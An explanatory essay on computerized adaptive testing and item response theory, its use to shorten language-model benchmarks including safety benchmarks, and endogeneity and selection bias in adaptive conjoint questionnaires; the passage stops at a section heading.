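To calibrate an item, the test maker gives it to a trial group and finds the difficulty b and discrimination a that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. The scale has no natural zero, so test makers usually set the group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national test for medical students. The bank was calibrated on answers from more than 40,000 fourth- and fifth-year students. The difficulties run from −1.11 to 1.44 and the discriminations from 0.44 to 1.52.

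In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calibrated their item banks on the answers of more than 3,000 language models. They dropped items that over 95% of the models got right, and items on which success had almost no correlation with the total score. After calibration, the computer treats a and b as known, although they are estimates and contain errors.

### Estimating ability

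After each answer, the computer finds the ability that makes all the answers so far most likely. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let P = σ(a(θ − b)) be the chance of a right answer at ability θ. The slope of the log-likelihood is the sum of a(y − P) over the items answered, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which this sum is zero. At that ability, the candidate's score, with each item weighted by its discrimination a, equals the expected score under the model.

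This doesn't work after only one answer. If the answer is right, y − P is positive at every ability, so the estimate is infinite. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, describe a procedure that avoids the problem by giving harder and harder items until the candidate makes a mistake, or easier and easier ones until the candidate succeeds.

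The alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the answers with a prior, an assumption about how ability is distributed before anyone has answered anything. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the slope of its logarithm is −θ, and the most probable ability solves

Σ a(y − P) = θ.

Hofmann and colleagues use this estimate for language models. Zheng and Li and their colleagues use the average of the posterior distribution instead of its peak. Either way, the prior pulls the estimate towards 0, but less so as answers accumulate.

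### A five-item test by hand

Suppose the bank has only five items. The last three columns give each item's information, a²P(1 − P), at the three ability estimates that come up during the test.

| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Information at 0 | Information at 0.40 | Information at 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 | used | used |
| B | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
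| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| E | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.36 | used |

The computer starts its estimate at 0, the average of the prior. Item A gives the most information there, so the computer presents it, and the candidate gets it right. The equation becomes 1 − σ(θ) = θ. Its solution is 0.40, because σ(0.40) is 0.60.

Item D is now the closest match in difficulty. But information grows with the square of discrimination, and item E comes out well ahead even though the candidate has only a 10% chance of answering it correctly. The computer asks E, and the candidate gets it wrong. The new equation is

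(1 − σ(θ)) − 2σ(2(θ − 1.5)) = θ,

which gives 0.27. The estimate barely moves, since the model expected a wrong answer. A right answer would have raised it to 1.35. The next item is C.

Maximum likelihood would give this candidate an estimate of 0.69 from the same two answers. The difference comes entirely from the prior, which still strongly affects the estimate after so few answers.

The standard error is roughly 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 is the prior's contribution. It falls from 1.00 before the test to 0.90 after the first answer and 0.81 after the second. Even if all five items matched the candidate's ability perfectly, the standard error would fall only to 0.58. To reach 0.3, the test would need about 41 perfectly matched items with a discrimination of 1, or 11 with a discrimination of 2.

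A test's stopping rule can combine a target standard error with limits on length. Li and colleagues gave at least 30 items and at most 500, stopping within that range once the standard error was low enough. When ability in the population has a standard deviation of 1, reliability is about 1 minus the squared standard error, so a standard error of 0.316 corresponds to a reliability of 0.90.

### When the early estimate is wrong

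A candidate whose real ability is −1 has a 27% chance of getting item A right. If they do, the estimate rises to 0.40 and the computer selects item E, as before. E is nearly useless for this candidate because its information at −1 is 0.03, compared with 0.25 for item B. The computer ranks B last because it calculates the information at the mistaken estimate of 0.40.

Highly discriminating items make this problem worse, because they are informative only within a narrow range of abilities. Chang and Ying proved that if all items have the same discrimination, choosing the most informative item makes the estimate converge to the true ability, and does so as efficiently as possible. When discriminations vary, the estimate can fail to converge. In their counterexample, the discrimination of the k-th item is k³. The starting estimate is too low, and the candidate gets the first items wrong and every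 later one right. The estimate still never comes within one unit of the true ability, because each new item is so discriminating that it can move the estimate only a tiny distance. Nobody can write such items, and the estimate does converge when discriminations stay within fixed limits. But a real test may end after 30 items, before the estimate has converged.

In 1996, Chang and Ying proposed choosing items by global information. Fisher information depends only on how fast the chance of success changes at the current estimate. Global information measures how well an item separates the current estimate from other abilities the candidate might have. If P₀ is the chance of success at the current estimate and P the chance at some other ability, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

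P₀ log(P₀/P) + (1 − P₀) log((1 − P₀)/(1 − P)).

The computer averages this over an interval around the estimate and picks the item with the highest average. The interval shrinks as the test goes on.

This would change the first question of the five-item test. Averaged over abilities from −2 to 2, item E scores 0.18 and item A scores 0.15, so the computer would start with E. As ability increases from 0 to 2, the chance of getting E right rises from 5% to 73%, while the chance for A rises only from 50% to 88%. Averaged from −1 to 1, A again scores higher than E, 0.041 to 0.034. As the interval narrows further, the ranking approaches the Fisher information ranking.

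A second proposal, from 1999, sorts the bank into layers by discrimination and uses the least discriminating layer first. The early items give a rough estimate of the candidate's ability, and the most discriminating items are saved until the estimate is good enough to choose the ones that suit the candidate. The two proposals can lead to different choices, since layering would keep item E for the end of the test.

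*a-Stratified Computerized Adaptive Testing in the Presence of Calibration Error* compares layering with choosing the most informative item and reports that layering gives slightly less precise ability estimates, although the loss is negligible in a test of 40 items. Layering also uses the item bank much more evenly and is less sensitive to errors in the items' calibration. In *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Gu, Ling and Qu (2019) at ETS attributed the loss of precision to having too few highly discriminating items late in the test. They recovered some of the precision by drawing more items from the upper layers. For a long test, then, the case for layering depends more on how it uses the item bank than on the early ability estimates.

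### Tests that must cover set topics

If a mathematics test has to cover both algebra and geometry, the computer can't always choose the most informative item. Suppose A and E in the five-item bank are algebra items, the other three are geometry items, and every candidate's first two questions must include one of each. After A, the computer has to choose C, which gives about a quarter less information than E.

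Real tests have many rules about which items they can use. Chang and Ying list a set proportion of items from each content area, correct answers spread about evenly over options A to D, and a limit on questions of the form "Which of the following is NOT true?" Other rules limit how often the computer may show each item. A simple program could find the topic furthest behind its quota and choose the most informative item in it. But the last question might then have to be a geometry item with the answer C when the bank has none left. The shadow-test method avoids this by assembling, before each question, a complete test that follows all the rules and includes every item the candidate has already answered. The computer then asks the most informative unanswered item in that test.

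These rules reduce precision, but without them the test may end up measuring something else. Hofmann and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to put six sets of questions for language models on a single ability scale. On TruthfulQA, one of the six sets, the model Amber-6.7B became less truthful as its training went on, but its estimated ability on the common scale rose. That scale gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend, which hid the decline. The researchers went back to a separate scale for each set.

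### How much shorter the tests are

Test makers usually describe the benefit of adapting as time saved at equal reliability, according to *Research Matters / 32* (2021). They could also keep the test the same length and report a more precise score. Zheng and colleagues did both with their medical bank. They simulated 3,600 candidates with abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5, and compared choosing the most informative items with choosing items at random.

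The adaptive test needed 58 items on average to reach a reliability of 0.90, about a third fewer than the 89 needed by the random test. To reach 0.95, the adaptive test needed 149 items. When both tests were fixed at 50 items, the typical error in the ability estimate was 0.40 for the adaptive test and 0.51 for the random one.

This is less than the saving of 50% or more that Weiss and Şahin report, perhaps partly because of the item bank. Its item difficulties have a standard deviation of only 0.20, so the computer had few suitable items for very strong or very weak candidates. Random selection is also easier to beat than a carefully designed fixed test. Weiss (2011) explains in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* that such a test often consists of discriminating items of average difficulty, which makes it precise for average candidates and much less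 precise for everyone else. An adaptive test therefore saves the most on candidates far from the average, provided that the bank has items for them.

### Language models as candidates

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, fixed sets that can contain thousands of questions. A model's score is usually the percentage it answers correctly. Since 2025, several groups have replaced the full set with an adaptive test.

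Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. Unlike ordinary benchmarking, it selects items adaptively and reports an ability estimate instead of a percentage. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers also scored randomly selected items on the ability scale. They calibrated the items on 102 language models and then tested six others, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. To check validity, they measured the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that test the same skill.

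| Items per benchmark | Random items, percentage score | Random items, ability score | Adaptive items, ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the scoring, but adaptive selection did more to keep scores steady during training. With 100 items, a measure of how much scores jumped between successive points in training was 19.8 for random items with percentage scores, 17.8 for random items with ability scores and 6.1 for adaptive items. Fifty adaptive items did better than the percentage score on the full benchmarks, with a rank distance of 8.8 against 9.1 and a jump measure of 6.5 against 23.8.

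The number of items needed to test a model also changes during training. When the researchers stopped at a set standard error on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense, testing one model took around 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. If the aim is only to rank models, the test can stop even sooner. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) stops once the models are clearly separated, and it used 32% fewer items than an adaptive test of fixed length. It works with graded scores as well as right-or-wrong ones.

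Li and colleagues compared their adaptive ability estimates with the abilities they calculated from the whole bank. On HellaSwag, 41 of about 5,600 items gave an average error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. The advantage in accuracy mostly disappears when the abilities are converted back to percentages. On HellaSwag, the adaptive test was off by 2.0 percentage points and the random one by 2.4. On TruthfulQA, 100 random items did slightly better than 48 adaptive ones, with an error of 2.1 points compared with 2.3. The adaptive test still used about half as many items or fewer.

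#### Medical knowledge

Zheng and colleagues gave their medical test to 38 language models. Each model answered all 2,815 questions and then took an adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of its ability estimate fell to 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, ranging from 23 for three of the weaker models to 73 for the strongest. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank, with a typical error of 0.150. The average time per model fell from almost seven hours to about eight minutes.

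Random tests of the same length had a typical error of 0.174, even after the researchers averaged the results of 100 tests for each model. The random tests underestimated the best models because they included too few hard questions, and they ranked the top model third.

The researchers also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models exactly as the full bank did. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, so the correlation is safer to rely on. Several neighbouring models were 0.01 or less apart on the full bank, and errors of around 0.15 should have made at least some of them swap places.

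#### Safety

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. Here "ability" means a tendency to respond safely, for instance by refusing a harmful request. The researchers held back ten models at a time, calibrated the items on the rest, and looked for the smallest adaptive test whose ranking of the ten correlated at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's. The last column gives the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items, under whichever of two scoring methods did better.

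| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection gave no benefit on HarmBench and did worse than random selection on SafetyBench. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it with 3,000. One possible cause is that Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 models for calibrating more than 11,000 items, though they had no more models for WMDP. A lack of variety in the selected items may also have contributed. A fixed subset drawn equally from four bands of difficulty reached 0.91, also with 3,000 items.

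The AIR-Bench result is the most impressive in the table but also the easiest to misuse. The benchmark has 314 risk categories, and six prompts can cover at most six of them. Six prompts may be enough to tell which of ten models is generally safer, but they can't show whether a model gives dangerous answers in a particular category. A developer who needs to know that has to set content constraints or run the full benchmark. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also warns that new safety tests may have no calibrated question bank to select from.

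*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark. Random sampling can remain competitive, particularly when new models are much stronger than the ones used for calibration. Li and colleagues saw some of this on ARC, a set of science questions, where their average error was 0.084 when they split the models at random but 0.126 when they calibrated on older models and tested newer ones. Hofmann and colleagues point to a more basic limit. Items that no calibration model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so their difficulty ratings don't separate hard items from very hard ones, and a stronger model soon reaches these items.

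### Questions without a right answer

Each of these tests has a scoring key, which the computer uses to decide which way to move the estimate. A medical question has a correct option, and a safety benchmark has a rule or a judge that marks each response as safe or unsafe. A preference question has no key, because the developer wants to learn the rater's choice itself, and a rater who prefers a short answer to a long one is neither right nor wrong.

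A pair of answers has no key marking the correct choice, so it has no difficulty in the sense that a test item does. A developer could approximate calibration by asking many raters about the same pair and recording how often they agree. But the pairs are usually new, and each may be judged only once, so the developer has to use the reward model, which the labels are meant to improve, to predict how informative a pair will be.

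An answer key also helps to expose bad questions. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100 items drawn at random from MMLU included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 when the items were selected adaptively. If the key is wrong, strong models often "fail" the item, so its discrimination is low and the computer rarely picks it. Answers to a preference question can look just as erratic, either because some raters were careless or because careful raters wanted different things.

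## Why adaptively chosen questions can bias the estimates

In an adaptive questionnaire, unlike a fixed one, an error in a shopper's answer also affects which questions she gets next. This dependence of questions on noise in earlier answers causes endogeneity bias. Hauser and Toubia argued in 2005 that it makes Adaptive Conjoint Analysis overestimate partworths, and small ones by a larger percentage than big ones. Liu, Otter and Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) that analysts can ignore the problem once they have the data. The two claims are compatible, but the reply holds only under conditions that are easily violated.

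### Two features and one slip

Suppose a handle is worth 12 points to a shopper and a logo is worth 10. The computer first asks her whether she prefers a bag with a handle or a bag with a logo, and by how much. The accurate answer is 2 points in the handle's favour, but her answer is off by 4 points, upwards or downwards with equal chance, so she reports either 6 or −2.

The computer then offers her the same bag with and without one feature. Utility balance favours the pair with the smaller predicted gap, so the computer picks the feature that now looks less valuable. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that she answers this second question without error.

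If she reported 6, the logo looks less valuable, so the computer asks about it. She correctly answers that it is worth 10, and adding 6 gives 16 for the handle. If she reported −2, the handle looks less valuable, so the computer asks about that instead. She correctly answers that it is worth 12, and adding 2 gives 14 for the logo.

| First answer | Second question is about | Estimate for the handle | Estimate for the logo |
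|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | the logo | 16 | 10 |
| −2 | the handle | 12 | 14 |
| Average | | 14 | 12 |
| True value | | 12 | 10 |

Both averages are 2 points too high, which is 17% for the handle and 20% for the logo. If the computer always asked about the logo, the same slips would make the handle's estimate 16 or 8, which average to the correct 12, and the logo's estimate would always be 10. The adaptive rule instead asks about whichever feature the slip made look worse than the other, which corrects that feature's estimate but leaves the other's too high.

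Hauser and Toubia's proof, in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*, covers any error e that averages zero. Let f be the density of e, and d the true gap between the handle and the logo. The computer asks about the logo when e is at least −d, and the handle's estimate is then off by e. Otherwise it asks about the handle, and the logo's estimate is off by −e. The average errors are therefore

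handle: ∫ e f(e) de, for e from −d to ∞

logo: −∫ e f(e) de, for e from −∞ to −d.

Because e averages zero over its whole range, these two amounts are equal. They are also positive, and the same number of points is a larger percentage of a smaller partworth. (The proof's closing sentence has the larger and smaller partworths the wrong way round, but the algebra is right.)

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the bias is s times the height of the standard normal curve at d/s. With s = 4 and a gap d of 2 points, the bias is 1.4 points. With a gap of 10 points, it is only 0.07 points, because an error would rarely make the logo look more valuable than the handle. In this example, the bias is mainly a problem for features that the shopper values about equally.

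### The winner's curse

A real interview has far more questions to choose from. The program predicts the shopper's answer to each candidate pair and picks a pair whose prediction is close to zero. Some predictions are too low by chance, and the program is most likely to pick those pairs.

Two pairs might both have a true gap of 6 points, with each prediction equally likely to be 4 or 8. The program picks the pair with the lower prediction, which is 4 three times out of four and 8 otherwise. The average prediction for the chosen pair is therefore 5, but the shopper's average answer is 6. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. When companies bid for something that is worth the same to all of them, the winner is usually one that overestimated its value and so pays too much.

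When an answer is larger than predicted, the program widens the estimated gap between the two products. This raises the sum of the partworths if the favoured product has more of the features that differ, lowers it if that product has fewer, and leaves it about the same if both products have the same number. Hauser and Toubia used this reasoning to predict the effect of the winner's curse, then tested the prediction with simulations.

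The simulated shoppers rated ten features and compared ten pairs of products. Their true partworths ranged from 0 to 100, and their responses had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The researchers estimated partworths with the program's own least-squares method and compared its usual rule for choosing pairs, utility balance, with a random choice among the pairs it would otherwise have considered. When the favoured product had more features, each answer raised the average partworth by 1.25 points under utility balance but lowered it by 0.10 under random choice. The overall bias was 4.21 points under utility balance and 0.11 under random choice.

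Another test limited the program to pairs with equal numbers of features on both sides. The winner's curse should then have no effect on the sum of the partworths, and the measured bias of −0.25 was not significant. Across interviews of different lengths, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so an analyst who follows the estimates during an interview could mistake the bias for a change in the shopper's tastes.

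The most direct test kept all the questions the program had chosen but drew new errors for the answers. The questions were as balanced as before, but they no longer depended on the errors in the data. The bias fell to 0.20 points, which was not significant. So the same errors have to influence both the choice of questions and the estimates to cause the bias, and balanced questions alone are not enough.

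### How much it matters

To see which partworths suffer most, Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 shoppers with identical tastes, who each answered 20 pairs about a laptop bag. The program used the shoppers' ratings to select the pairs, but the researchers left the ratings out of the estimation. These are some of the ten features:

| Feature | True partworth | Average estimate | Overestimate | True dollar value | Estimated dollar value |
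|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 18.1% | $15 | $15 |
| Price ($70 instead of $100) | 20 | 23.6 | 18.0% | $30 | $30 |
| Logo | 30 | 34.0 | 13.3% | $45 | $43 |
| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | 10.8% | $75 | $70 |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | 11.6% | $150 | $142 |

The estimated partworths are too high, but most of the dollar values are too low because the program converts points into dollars using the partworth for price. That partworth is one of the small ones, and its estimate is 18% too high, so the shopper seems to care more about money than she does. Across the nine other features, the estimated willingness to pay is about 5.6% too low. If the boot cost $145 to make, including it would be worthwhile under the true partworths but not under the estimates.

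An error of this size can affect real decisions. Colgate introduced a leak-proof cap for its body washes that raised costs by only a few per cent, and later research suggested that buyers would not pay enough to justify it.

With metric answers, utility balance increases random error as well as bias, so researchers can't justify it as accepting a little bias in return for less random error. Suppose a handle and a logo are worth 10 points each and a boot is worth 20. Two perfectly balanced pairs would be the handle against the logo, and the handle and logo together against the boot. An accurate shopper answers 0 both times. She would give the same answers if the features were worth 1, 1 and 2 points, or 50, 50 and 100, so we can't tell from her answers how large the partworths are. Real pairs aren't perfectly balanced, but they are close enough to cause some of the same problem. In simulations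 based on the laptop bag, the adaptive questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set that varied the features independently.

Hauser and Toubia considered these problems modest. The bias was 12% to 18% in their simulations, while the errors in real shoppers' answers were about 21% of total utility. They concluded that the choice of questions would change only business decisions highly sensitive to the partworths.

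The field data are harder to interpret. Toubia and colleagues randomly assigned 88 people to answer fixed questions about the laptop bag and 80 to answer adaptive ones. Partworths estimated from 16 questions per person were on average 42% larger in the adaptive group. The handle's estimated value was $15.54 in the fixed group and $27.91 in the adaptive group, so only the adaptive results supported selling it for $20.

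These differences are much larger than the simulated ones, and endogeneity bias may explain only part of them. The two groups may have had somewhat different tastes. Green, Krieger and Agarwal offered another explanation in 1991: people like to use the whole answer scale, so they exaggerate small preferences when the pairs are evenly matched. In the simulations, small partworths had the largest percentage bias, but in the field data this pattern was weak and not significant.

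### When tastes differ

An adaptive questionnaire can also give biased estimates when everyone answers perfectly. Suppose shoppers value a handle and a logo at anywhere from 0 to 20 points each, with every value equally likely, so the average for each feature is 10. Each shopper first compares the two features, and the computer then shows her a direct question about the one she values less.

Each shopper's two answers determine both of her partworths exactly. But only shoppers who value the handle less than the logo answer directly about the handle, and their answers average 6.67. If the analyst fits a single pair of partworths to everybody's answers, both features come out at 6.67, a third too low. This selection bias across respondents grows with the variety of tastes. If the values are spread evenly over a range of δ points on either side of the average, the direct answers average δ/3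 too low.

Differences in taste can bias pooled estimates, but pooling removes the bias caused by noise in the earlier example, where the handle was worth 12 and the logo 10. If many shoppers share those values and make the same random slips of 4 points, averaging their separate estimates gives 14 and 12. A single regression on all their answers gives 12 and 10, because the slips in the first answers cancel out.

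Hauser and Toubia separated the two biases by simulating 1,000 shoppers with varied tastes. They kept the questions the program had selected and redrew the response errors, the tastes or both. In the table, the pooled estimates come from one regression on everyone's answers, and the last column gives the bias from noise in each person's own answers.

| Simulated data | Bias in pooled estimates | Endogeneity bias, in points |
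|---|---|---|
| Original answers | −41% | 6.3 |
| New errors, same tastes | −42% | −0.5 |
| Same errors, new tastes | 2% | 6.9 |
| New errors and new tastes | 1% | 0.1 |

The pooled estimates were also wrong relative to one another. After rescaling, the handle's partworth was 50% too low and the boot's was 7% too high. If tastes vary more for some features than for others, the errors become hard to predict.

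In the laptop-bag study, the adaptive group's answers gave very different estimates depending on how the researchers combined them. The handle was worth 55.5 points when they averaged the individual estimates, but 16.4 when they pooled the answers. With the fixed questions, the two calculations gave 28.0 and 29.3. Overall, the adaptive group's partworths were 42% above the fixed group's when estimated individually, but 53% below when pooled. The gap between the adaptive group's own two results is better evidence of a problem than the comparison between groups, because it cannot come from differences between the people in them.

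Hierarchical Bayes does not solve the problem, because it pulls each estimate towards a population average that is also biased. When Hauser and Toubia applied it to adaptive questions in a simulation, the estimated averages were significantly too low.

### The likelihood reply

Liu, Otter and Allenby started from the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible set of partworths. According to the likelihood principle, this function contains all the information the data provide about the partworths. Bayesian analysis satisfies this principle because it uses only the likelihood and a prior.

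Let β be the shopper's partworths, x₁ and x₂ the first two questions, and y₁ and y₂ her answers. The probability of the interview so far is

P(x₁) · P(y₁ | x₁, β) · P(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · P(y₂ | x₂, β).

The factor for the second question, P(x₂ | x₁, y₁), does not contain β. The program chooses the question using only x₁ and y₁, so the true partworths can influence the choice only through the recorded answer y₁. If a fixed rule determines the question, the factor is 1. The same is true of every later question. The likelihood, as a function of β, is therefore the same as if the researcher had chosen all the questions in advance, and the analyst can ignore the selection rule.

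The two-feature example shows how this can be true even though the estimates are biased. Suppose the analyst knows that slips are always 4 points up or down, sees a first answer of 6, and learns that the logo is worth 10. The handle must be worth either 12 or 20, depending on the direction of the slip. If both values seemed equally likely beforehand, they still do, and the best estimate is their average, 16. The best estimate would also be 16 if the computer had been set to ask about the logo regardless of the first answer, so knowing the selection rule gives the analyst no reason to change it.

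Hauser and Toubia's calculation holds the true values at 12 and 10 and averages over the answers the shopper might have given, whereas the analyst holds the answers fixed and considers the values that might have produced them. If most shoppers value a handle at about 12, the analyst should include that in the prior. With a prior that makes 12 three times as likely as 20, the estimate falls from 16 to 14.

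Liu, Otter and Allenby accept that the estimates are biased over repeated samples, and have demonstrated it themselves. In a shorter version of their argument, in conference proceedings published by Sawtooth Software (2008), they simulated shoppers who valued two features at 1 and 2 points and whose answers had a standard deviation of 5. The first question measured one feature and the second measured the other. The third asked about the difference between the features if the first two answers had the same sign, and about their sum otherwise. This rule imitates utility balance.

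The simulation used every answer, and the average estimates were still 1.198 and 2.406, about 20% too high. Averaging over a million simulated shoppers did not remove the bias, because the researchers estimated each shopper's partworths separately from only three answers.

For an analyst with one set of answers and a good model, the likelihood is the better guide, but someone choosing a procedure to use on thousands of people should also know how its estimates behave on average. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* that the usual estimate of a treatment's effect is prone to bias in an adaptive trial, and that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) favours estimates that reduce or remove this bias. Liu, Otter and Allenby themselves accept that repeated-sample simulations are useful for designing studies.

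They also defend utility balance as accepting some bias to reduce variance. For metric pairs, though, Hauser and Toubia's simulations showed both bias and lower efficiency, and their field data showed larger response errors with the adaptive questions. Ignoring the selection rule during the analysis does not make the questions it selected more informative.

### Answers that must stay in the analysis

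The selection rule drops out of the likelihood only if the analysis includes the answers that the program used to choose questions. If the analyst discards the first answer, the probability of the second question depends on the shopper's partworths, because they influenced the missing answer. A correct likelihood must then average over every first answer she might have given, and over every possible first question too if the analyst doesn't know which one she saw.

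Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument from metric answers to plain choices. They claim only that the estimates are consistent, meaning that the estimates approach the truth as the sample grows. Unbiased estimates would be right on average at any sample size, but standard estimators for choice models rarely achieve this even with fixed questions.

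They tested the argument on 10,000 simulated travellers choosing among monthly transport plans. Each menu offered three plans and the option to reject them all. The first two menus were random. From the third onwards, the program recommended the plans it predicted the traveller would like best, based on all their earlier choices. The researchers then estimated average preferences with hierarchical Bayes, both with and without the first two menus.

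The average traveller would pay $100 a month for access to public transport. The other preference in the table, the value of having any plan at all before counting what it includes, was −$50.

| Last menu used | Transport, all menus | Transport, first two left out | Any plan, all menus | Any plan, first two left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $96 | $191 | −$50 | $99 |
| 4 | $96 | $133 | −$49 | −$19 |
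| 8 | $98 | $104 | −$52 | −$26 |
| 16 | $99 | $100 | −$51 | −$42 |

With all the menus included, the estimates were close to the truth from the start. With the first two left out, the program's third menu nearly doubled the estimated value of public transport, because the people offered it had often already shown a taste for it and the model had no data on those earlier choices. Adding later menus reduced the error, since their selection depended increasingly on choices that were still in the data. Even with 14 menus, the estimated value of having any plan was about $8 too high, or roughly four standard errors.

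Danaf and colleagues attribute the bias in Hauser and Toubia's simulation to the same kind of omission, because the program used the shoppers' ratings to choose the pairs but the estimation left them out. This can't be the whole explanation, since the tests of the winner's curse used the program's own method, which includes the ratings, and Liu, Otter and Allenby found bias with every answer included. But the omission could explain why hierarchical Bayes failed in Hauser and Toubia's simulation, if they left out the ratings there as well.

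Analysts can easily drop such answers by accident. A transport survey may ask whether someone would buy a car, and offer car journeys only to those who say yes. An analyst who treats the car question as screening and models only the later choices omits an answer that determined the options. The same problem arises if an analyst splits an adaptive survey into urban and suburban trips and analyses them separately, when answers about one kind of trip influenced questions about the other.

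Thomas Otter gives a similar warning in the Sawtooth Software proceedings about the tournament in Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint. The shopper's earlier answers determine which products enter the tournament, so an analyst who applies standard methods to the tournament alone can draw the wrong conclusions.

### When the response model is wrong

The likelihood argument also assumes that the model of the answers is correct. Suppose the first extra hour of battery life is worth 10 points to a shopper and each further hour is worth 4, but the analyst's model gives every hour the same value. The estimate is 10 points per hour if all the questions are about one extra hour, but 6 if they are all about three extra hours, which are worth 18 points in total. Because the model is wrong, the estimate depends on which questions the program asked, even with no noise or missing answers.

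Selection bias across respondents is a case of this. In the example with perfect answers, the pooled regression used all the shoppers' answers but still gave 6.67 instead of 10, because it assumed that everyone had the same tastes. A model that allows for different tastes can use each person's first answer to account for the question that followed. Danaf and colleagues add that people may learn, tire or change their preferences during a survey, and that most models don't account for this. A language model that judges answers in place of people could introduce another such error if its judgments differ systematically from theirs.

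### Methods with less bias

The metric version of the polyhedral method chooses questions to target the greatest uncertainty about the partworths, not the smallest predicted answer. It also makes each new question's feature differences orthogonal to those of earlier questions, which avoids the inefficiency of asking for similar trade-offs repeatedly.

In simulations that Toubia and colleagues published in 2003, the bias was at most 1% for the polyhedral method and 6.6% for Adaptive Conjoint Analysis. Hauser and Toubia suggest that the polyhedral method avoids the winner's curse because it doesn't select questions for their low predictions. They support this with simulations but have no general proof.

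Utility balance can improve efficiency when respondents simply choose between options. When Hauser and Toubia wrote, many balanced choice designs also used a pretest to set the questions and then gave every respondent the same ones, so an error in one person's answer could not affect that person's later questions.

Hauser and Toubia also tested polyhedral choice questions that did adapt to the individual. They simulated 200 shoppers, each answering 16 questions with four products, and estimated the partworths with hierarchical Bayes. They sorted the true partworths into 12 groups by size and compared the average error in each group with the error from fixed questions. None of the differences was significant, and the adaptive questions were 3% more efficient. The adaptive questions therefore did not noticeably distort small partworths relative to large ones in that setting, but the test could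 not detect a bias shared by both sets of questions.

Danaf and colleagues cite other work on bias in adaptive choice surveys. Bradley and Daly (1993) warned of bias when tastes vary. Fowkes (2007) found significant bias when he fitted a model to several respondents together but none when he analysed them one by one, which is the pattern selection bias would produce. Plain choices may avoid the particular problem with balanced metric pairs, but the analyst still has to keep the answers that determined the questions and allow for differences between people.

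## When reported precision is too high

An adaptive procedure can give estimates that are close to the truth but less precise than reported. Test makers use the reported precision to decide when a test can stop, and examiners use it to decide whether a ranking of essays is good enough to set grades. In adaptive tests, the overstatement comes from errors in the item bank, while in essay comparisons it comes from pairing each essay with others of similar quality.

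### Items that look better than they are

Suppose an item's real discrimination is 1.0, but the trial data put it at 1.4. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so the computer calculates the item's information as 1.96 times its real value. It therefore picks the item more often than it should, and each time the overestimate makes the candidate's reported standard error too small. If the trial data had put discrimination at 0.6 instead, the computer would have underestimated the item's information but rarely picked it, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance, and it works like the winner's curse in conjoint interviews.

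Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe a simulated bank of 100 copies of one item with a discrimination of 1.4. The copies differed only in their small random calibration errors, and their estimated discriminations ranged from 1.29 to 1.52. A fixed test made of the ten copies that looked most informative seemed to carry 20% more information than it did.

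A larger bank makes the problem worse because the highest of many estimates tends to include a larger error. Suppose that every item has a true discrimination of 1.0 and that calibration errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate among 10 items will average about 1.31, so that item will appear to provide 1.7 times its real information. Among 100 items, the highest estimate will average about 1.50, which gives 2.3 times the real information. In a real bank the items differ in discrimination, so part of a high estimate is real and the overstatement is smaller. But an adaptive test chooses each item from all those remaining, so it searches for extreme estimates more thoroughly than someone assembling a fixed test of 40 items.

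### How large the overstatement is

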